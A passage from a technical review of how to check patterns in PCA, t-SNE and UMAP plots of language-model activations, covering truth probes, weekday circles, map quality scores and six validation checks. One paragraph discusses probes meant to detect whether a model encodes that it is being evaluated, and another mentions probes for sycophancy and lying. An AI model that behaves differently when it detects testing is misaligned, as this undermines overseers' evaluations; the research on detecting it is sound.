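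An AUROC of 0 requires as much information as an AUROC of 1, because it means the two classes are perfectly separated but in reverse order. The early layers may represent whether the city and country match, which makes an ordinary statement true but a negated one false. A plot of ordinary statements at layer 7 could therefore show a clean split between true and false statements that mostly reflected this match rather than truth.

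Poulis and colleagues measured this change by comparing a general direction, which separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, with a direction that reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction was dominant by the middle layers. Probes from these layers also worked on negated statements, so the reading holds for simple facts at a suitable layer. The probes became less reliable when judging a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

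Transfer also depends on the kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, or on a task where the expected answer was a lie, did not transfer to those five types, with an AUROC of about 0.28 for the lying task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes in three smaller models generally fail on new tasks. Pairs of probes transferred better when their directions were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59.

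A model can also have a truth direction when a plot shows no clear gap between true and false statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B encodes whether a statement is true, at least for facts the model knows. Yet true and false statements did not form distinct clusters in a three-dimensional plot. The researchers found the direction by comparing matched pairs of true and false statements, which cancels much of the variation between topics.

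### Attention and MLP outputs

Differences in the text are less likely to explain the separation that Ning and colleagues found between attention and MLP outputs. Every token produces both kinds of vector, so the two groups come from the same passages. The labels are also certain, because the researchers know which component produced each vector.

They fitted PCA to all the vectors from the middle blocks but plotted only averages over their texts. Averaging makes the plot clearer by removing most of the variation between texts. But the averages can be far apart even if many of the individual vectors overlap.

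Their UMAP plots show individual vectors. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, using the angle between vectors as the distance, then placed 500,000 others on the fitted map. The attention and MLP outputs again occupied distinct regions. UMAP places a new point near its closest neighbours in the fitting set, so this suggests that most of the new vectors were closest to vectors of the same type. The result is a useful check on held-out vectors, although both samples came from the same texts.

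They also ran UMAP repeatedly, and the separation appeared every time in both GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The GPT-2 maps were very consistent. Some of the LLaMA maps contained a few distant points, which squeezed the rest into a small part of the plot. This happened in three of the six example maps they show, and was severe in one.

Ning and colleagues looked for the outliers from one map in the first 15 of their 64 texts and found them in only two. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, from the MLP in block 20, at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe. The other had 137, all from the attention layer in block 19. Nearly all of these were at a vertical bar, a character often used to draw tables, but not every vertical bar produced an outlier.

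The pancake outlier and the table outliers nearly overlapped on the map. The table outliers had cosine similarities of around 0.9 with each other, but the similarity between the pancake vector and one of the table vectors was only about 0.08, which means those two were nearly at right angles. A reader looking at the map would probably have taken all of the outliers for one group.

The cause of the outliers is still unclear. Ning and colleagues spent a day adjusting UMAP's settings without getting rid of them. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors made the problem worse, with extreme outliers in nearly every run. The main separation persisted throughout, so it seems safe to accept as a description of the vectors, but the positions of the outliers are less trustworthy.

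It is less certain what the separation implies about how the models work. Attention layers and MLPs write to the residual stream through different weights, so their outputs might differ even if training had not given them different roles. Running the same analysis on an untrained model would help separate the effects of architecture and training. It is also unclear which version of GPT-2 the plots show. Ning and colleagues name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but number the blocks from 0 to 11, as in the smallest version.

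### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of recurring parts, then grouped parts that pointed in similar directions and examined each group with PCA. In GPT-2, days, months and years of the twentieth century all formed circles. The circles were usually clearest on the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was active.

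A circle can appear in a plot without being useful to the model. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 had the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did well on the month questions.

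They then tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle by changing it:

1. Run PCA on the activations at the day's token and keep five components.
2. Train a linear probe to map day number α to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) on a circle.
3. Move a prompt's activation to the point for a different day, and replace everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

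In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. This is much stronger evidence than the plot that the circle contains most of the information the model uses about the day in the question.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circle in the plot therefore doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around it, as a person might count forward on a clock face.

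The main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that represents the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. If it had already wrapped the total around a twelve-month circle, it would have output 2. At the final token, where the calculation happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

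They also found that switching off 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving a point on the circle changes which month enters the sum. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.

Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very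 rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates "early" from "late", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but the part of that representation it uses lies almost entirely outside the circle's plane.

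In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested whether activations from ordinary text fill the space between the days. They collected 49,678 short web excerpts ending in a weekday, fitted PCA to a third of them and plotted the rest. Points for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the plot seemed to show activations between the days.

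To find out why, they made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any effect of the preceding text that shifts all seven days equally. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven clear clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text moving the whole circle, and hardly any from activations that represented something between two days.

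Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. In support of this, moving steadily around the circle at layer 2 had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. Changes at layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect, which may explain why earlier work found continuity. They warn that the sensitivity measurements are not conclusive on their own. Weekdays are naturally distinct, so the result may not extend to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

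### What made some readings hold up

Held-out data revealed a flaw only when it differed from the fitting data in a relevant way. The problem with the harm classifiers showed up immediately on prompts from other datasets, but not on new prompts from the same datasets. Similarly, testing an early-layer probe on more sentences like "Paris is in France" could not have revealed that its predictions would reverse on negated sentences.

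Matched controls were better for finding the cause. The cleaned prompts keep the structure of a request and change its content, and the seven versions of each web excerpt keep the context and change the day. Attention and MLP outputs are already matched, since both come from the same tokens. This is one reason the separation between them is convincing as a description, though nobody has shown what it does.

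Only an intervention can show that a model uses a pattern, but a successful intervention doesn't prove that the researcher has named the pattern correctly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods of finding truth directions by how well they identified true statements and by how much intervening on those directions changed a model's outputs. One direction had nearly the largest effect on the outputs but failed the tests of accuracy and generalisation, so it wasn't a reliable measure of truth.

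## How can a pattern seen in a plot be checked?

Researchers often read t-SNE and UMAP maps for information that the maps don't preserve. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, searched visualisation journals and conferences for papers since 2008 that analysed data with these or similar plots. They found 312 and kept 136. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method.

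Jeon and colleagues sorted the papers' uses of plots into seven tasks. Based on earlier experiments and user studies, they judged t-SNE and UMAP better for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They judged PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) better for comparing distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, and how well labelled classes separate. They counted it as misuse when a paper used a method for a task better suited to the other pair. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate. Papers published after well-known guides to reading these plots showed a similar pattern.

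The review counts uses of unsuitable methods, which may be more common than false conclusions. Its rule is strict enough that looking for clusters in a PCA plot counts as misuse, even though a gap in the plot reflects a real distance. About half the uses of PCA and MDS counted as misuse too. The reviewed papers were about visual analysis, so the rate could differ for plots of neural network activations.

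To learn why misuse happens, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive map, four of them without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists, five of whom blamed polished software that makes t-SNE and UMAP easier to run than the alternatives. Adjusting the settings until groups appear is especially risky because t-SNE can split data that has no groups into apparent groups.

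### Measuring how faithful a map is

Two common scores compare a finished map with the original vectors. Neighbour preservation is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all n points:

Q(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

Nᵢ is the set of point i's neighbours in the original space, and Mᵢ is the set of its neighbours on the map. A random arrangement scores about k/(n − 1), which is 0.3% for 10 neighbours and 3,000 vectors. The other score, distance correlation, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between original distances and map distances over all pairs of points.

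De Bodt and colleagues computed both scores for their four datasets, using 10 neighbours.

| Data | Score | PCA | MDS | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | Neighbours | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| | Distances | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Developing brain tissue | Neighbours | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| | Distances | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genomes | Neighbours | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
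| | Distances | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Neighbours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| | Distances | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours on every dataset, and either PCA or MDS preserved distances best. But the Wikipedia vectors, which came from a language model, are probably the closest of the four to activations, and there PCA scored only 0.32 on distances, barely ahead of t-SNE. The usual advice to choose PCA for distances may therefore not hold for activations, and explained variance alone doesn't show when it will. The first two components held about as little of the variance in the human genomes (5.8%) as in the Wikipedia vectors (6.6%), yet PCA scored 0.83 on the genomes.

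The result also depends on how one compares distances. De Bodt and colleagues report a third score, based on how much the ratio of map distance to original distance varies between pairs. By that score, t-SNE did better than PCA on all four datasets, probably because PCA can put points that are far apart in the original data almost on top of each other.

The best possible score for a dataset is usually unknown, so neighbour preservation and distance correlation can't show whether a map is good enough. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. MDS had by far the best distance correlation on the Wikipedia paragraphs, but its map was the fuzzy cloud with no visible topics.

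The two quality scores also don't measure how wide a gap really is. In the earlier example with one distance within clusters and another between them, adding a constant to every squared distance cut the silhouette score almost to zero but left the t-SNE map unchanged. The quality scores don't change either, because each point has the same neighbours as before and correlation isn't affected by shifts or changes of scale.

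An average over the whole map hides bad regions. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) presents a viewer that shows how well different parts of a map preserve their neighbourhoods, so a user can inspect the points around a suspicious gap. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) tests for unreliable placements, and the perturbation and singularity scores of Liu and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

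### Six checks, in order

Quality scores describe the whole map, so a particular pattern has to be checked with separate tests. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first, because if the pattern fails one, the rest may be unnecessary.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Vary the seed, starting layout and perplexity | The pattern comes from one run or one setting |
| 2. Plot structureless data of the same size | The method draws such patterns in any data |
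| 3. Measure the separation in the full vectors | The map exaggerates or rearranges the groups |
| 4. Train a probe and test it on another source | The groups separate only within one dataset |
| 5. Recolour by length, topic and format | The gap is real but has the wrong name |
| 6. Intervene on the direction | The model doesn't use the difference |

One check is to rerun t-SNE with different settings and see whether the pattern remains. Changing only the seed may not change the layout. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) ran variants of t-SNE on a dataset of cells with three seeds. Starting from PCA gave the same layout every time, while random starts moved the main clusters around but left them recognisable. A researcher whose software starts from PCA by default therefore has to change the starting layout as well. Perplexities of 10, 30 and 100 would be a reasonable range for a few thousand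 vectors. Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing between settings with a quality score rather than by eye, and de Bodt and colleagues ask researchers to report the range they tried.

One check is to make the same plot from structureless data and see whether the pattern still appears. The simplest baseline is to shuffle each column of the activation table separately, which keeps the column's values but destroys the relations between columns. A stricter one is to draw random vectors from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These vectors have about the same explained variance as the real data, but no clusters. For a plot of successive layers, a random walk is the better baseline. The check also matters for UMAP. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) reproduces a warning from UMAP's creators that it can find structure in noise.

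Another check is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels. *Machine-learning clustering of close-in exoplanet populations* (2026) reports a silhouette score of 0.305 in a t-SNE map, against an average of −0.085 with shuffled labels. This comparison is informative when the labels come from outside the data. If a clustering algorithm chose the groups, they beat shuffled labels too easily, because the algorithm would find groups with a positive score even in one round cloud. It is fairer to run the same algorithm on structureless data and compare the scores.

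**Separation in the full vectors.** The exoplanet study also computed the silhouette score in the original space. It was 0.316, so the map had hardly changed the overall separation. In *ClusterGraph* (2024), distances in the original ten dimensions contradicted a UMAP plot. One cluster looked like an outlier in the plot but was actually closer to the central cluster than another cluster that UMAP had drawn near the centre.

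Two groups of activations can have a silhouette score of only 0.02 and still be 20 standard deviations apart along one direction, so a low score doesn't show that the groups overlap. It also helps to find the line between the group averages using half the vectors, then measure the gap along it using the other half. Some separation is inevitable if the researcher defined the groups by drawing around clusters in the plot. For example, cutting a single bell curve in half gives two groups whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart.

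*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows why a probe's test data should come from a different source than its training data. Earlier work had trained linear probes to detect whether a model's activations encode that it is being tested. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. To rule out length as a cue, she sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and sampled the same number of user prompts for each bin.

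The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user prompts. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting user prompts in a formal tone had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both classes, the error on rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%. Even this improved probe may have learned to tell datasets apart rather than to detect evaluation, because its casual evaluation prompts and casual user prompts came from different datasets.

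*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses two further controls that are easy to copy. The first is to train the probe on shuffled labels, which should bring held-out accuracy down to chance. The second is to train a classifier on counts of short character sequences in the text instead of on the activations. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the labels can be predicted from the wording alone, and the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

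De Bodt and colleagues recommend colouring the points by any available information about the samples, including information not used to make the map. For prompts, length is an obvious candidate. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that language models linearly encode how much output remains, and *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) identified individual hidden units that carry information about length.

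If colouring the points by some property matches the gap between clusters, the next step is to remove the differences in that property and see what remains, though the available data may not allow this. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, chosen to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. At layer 32, a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters and a probe classified the types with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to subtract whatever in the activations could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

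The conclusion is too strong. The problems for each type of reasoning all came from a single benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark also subtracts the type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and they leave subtracting only option count and length to future work. Their experiment does show that reasoning can't be separated from format in this dataset, which is reason enough not to interpret the clusters as types of reasoning.

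**Intervention.** Adding any large vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour, so the effect of a chosen direction should be compared with that of random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues made this comparison on problems the model had got wrong. Pushing activations from one group's average towards another's corrected 40% of the problems, compared with 31.7% for 20 random directions (p = 0.286). But they used at most 15 problems, so the difference is about one problem, and the test could easily have missed a real effect. Even a clear effect would not establish what the direction represents, as the experiments on weekdays and truth showed.

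### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model represents urgency. She collects 1,500 urgent and 1,500 routine requests from a company's help desk and records the layer 16 activation at the last token of each. A t-SNE map with a perplexity of 30 shows two clusters, one for each group.

The two islands appear with three random starts, with a PCA start, and at perplexities of 10 and 100. A small third island appears in only one run, so she ignores it. Given random vectors with the same mean and covariance, t-SNE produces one continuous cloud. The silhouette score in the full vectors is only 0.03, but the two groups of held-out requests are four standard deviations apart along the line between the group averages. The gap is real, but the map makes it look much wider than it is in ordinary distance.

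A researcher's linear probe scores 97% on held-out requests from the help desk that supplied its training data. She then tests it on 800 requests from another company, half of them urgent, and it scores 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Something that separated urgent from non-urgent requests in the first dataset is mostly missing from the second.

Colouring the map by length shows that the islands mainly separate short requests from long ones. Most urgent requests were only a line or two, while most routine ones were long. Of the 3,000 requests, 87 are on the other group's island, and nearly all of these are long urgent requests or short routine ones. A classifier given only the number of tokens also scores 97%. At the second company, both kinds of request have similar lengths.

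She can't fix the original dataset by matching lengths, because too few of its urgent and routine requests are similar in length. Instead, she maps the 800 requests from the second company, and the urgent and routine ones are mixed together. A probe trained on half of these requests scores 64% on the other half. The model may therefore represent urgency, but far less clearly than the first map suggested, and a difference in vocabulary could still explain the result.

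Finally, she adds the difference between the original group averages to the activations for routine requests. The share of replies that recommend immediate action rises from 4% to 5%, but adding random directions gives shares of 3% to 6%. The replies also become about a third shorter, which doesn't happen with any random direction. The model does use this direction, but apparently to set the length of its replies.

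### Clustering and classifying on map coordinates

De Bodt and colleagues warn that the two plotted coordinates are a poor input for clustering or classification. In their figures, they use clusters found in a UMAP plot only as labels for the reader.

*ibUMAP* (2026) shows how unstable such clusters can be. It ran ordinary UMAP five times on the same 56,962 cells without fixing the seed, then ran the same clustering algorithm on each map. The maps looked alike, and the distances in any two runs typically had a correlation of 0.937. But about 21% of the cells typically changed cluster from one run to another, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. A new version of UMAP raised the correlation to 0.999, but 22% of the cells still changed cluster.

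Fixing the random seed gives the same clusters every time, but only by picking the same one of many possible answers. It is safer to cluster the original vectors, or a few dozen principal components, and then colour the points on the map by cluster. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) develops a method that works in this order, and traces the idea of drawing separately computed clusters onto a plot to early work by Shepard. If a cluster's points look scattered on the map, the disagreement is worth investigating.

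Researchers have not settled whether UMAP is safe for clustering when it keeps 5 to 10 dimensions, but the practice is common. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (2026), for example, reduces social media posts to two dimensions for viewing and five for clustering, as the topic-modelling tool BERTopic does, partly because clustering in more dimensions would be too slow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) cites Healy and McInnes, two of UMAP's creators, who recommend 4 to 10 dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues call the results promising but want more benchmarks and theory.

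Extra dimensions should reduce crowding, since ten dimensions can hold 11 equidistant clusters and a plane can hold only three. But they can't restore information lost before UMAP places the points, when it works out which points are neighbours and how strongly to connect them. That step is the same for two dimensions as for ten. Clusters found in a five-dimensional embedding will probably have fewer false breaks, but the embedding may exaggerate the gaps between them just as much, so they need the same checks.

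### Choosing a method

Finding outliers is the one task for which the advice in Jeon and colleagues' review seems risky for activations. They recommend t-SNE and UMAP, citing a user study in which people found outliers most accurately with those methods. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show extreme outliers as extreme. In one of their examples, a map shows two well-separated clusters even though a third of the data are outliers. The maps may be good at showing that a point falls between clusters, but distances in the original space better indicate how unusual the point is.

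Nearest neighbours are useful for comparing two models because they don't require shared axes. *Emblaze* (2022), which introduces a tool for comparing embedding spaces, reports that experts who examined individual examples already relied heavily on nearest neighbours. A researcher can find each prompt's 10 nearest neighbours in both models and compute the overlap with the formula for Q(k), using the second model in place of the map.

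| Purpose | Plot | Measure in the full vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Place new inputs | PCA fitted on a suitable reference set, or openTSNE's `transform` if a t-SNE map already exists | Distance from the PCA plane, and distance to the nearest vector in the fitting set |
| Find subgroups | t-SNE or UMAP, with several starting layouts and perplexities | Clusters computed without the map, then the six checks |
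| Spot outliers | PCA, including later components | Distance to the nearest neighbour |
| Compare a model before and after fine-tuning | One PCA fitted on both sets of activations | Shift in each prompt's activation |
| Compare unrelated models | A separate plot for each, without comparing positions | Overlap between each prompt's nearest neighbours |
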